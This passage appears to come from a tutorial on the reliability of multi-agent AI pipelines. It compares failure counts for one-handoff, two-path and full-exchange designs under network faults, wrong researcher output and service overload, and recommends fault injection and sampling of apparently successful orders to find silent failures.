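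| Most common fault | Failures with one handoff | Failures with two paths | Failures with full exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trouble | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| First researcher is wrong | 51 | 6 | 21 |
| Model service is overloaded | 8 | 10 | 36 |

Two paths are never the worst of the three here, so they are a reasonable choice if the developer doesn't know which fault is most common. But a simpler mechanism may work as well against a particular fault. If the coordinator resends a lost message once, one handoff succeeds 91% of the time during network trouble, the same as two paths, without needing a second researcher.

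Fault injection can replace the invented success rates in the first table with measured ones, but the number of times each fault occurs has to come from records of ordinary use. Those records won't include silent failures unless someone checks a sample of the orders that seemed to go well.
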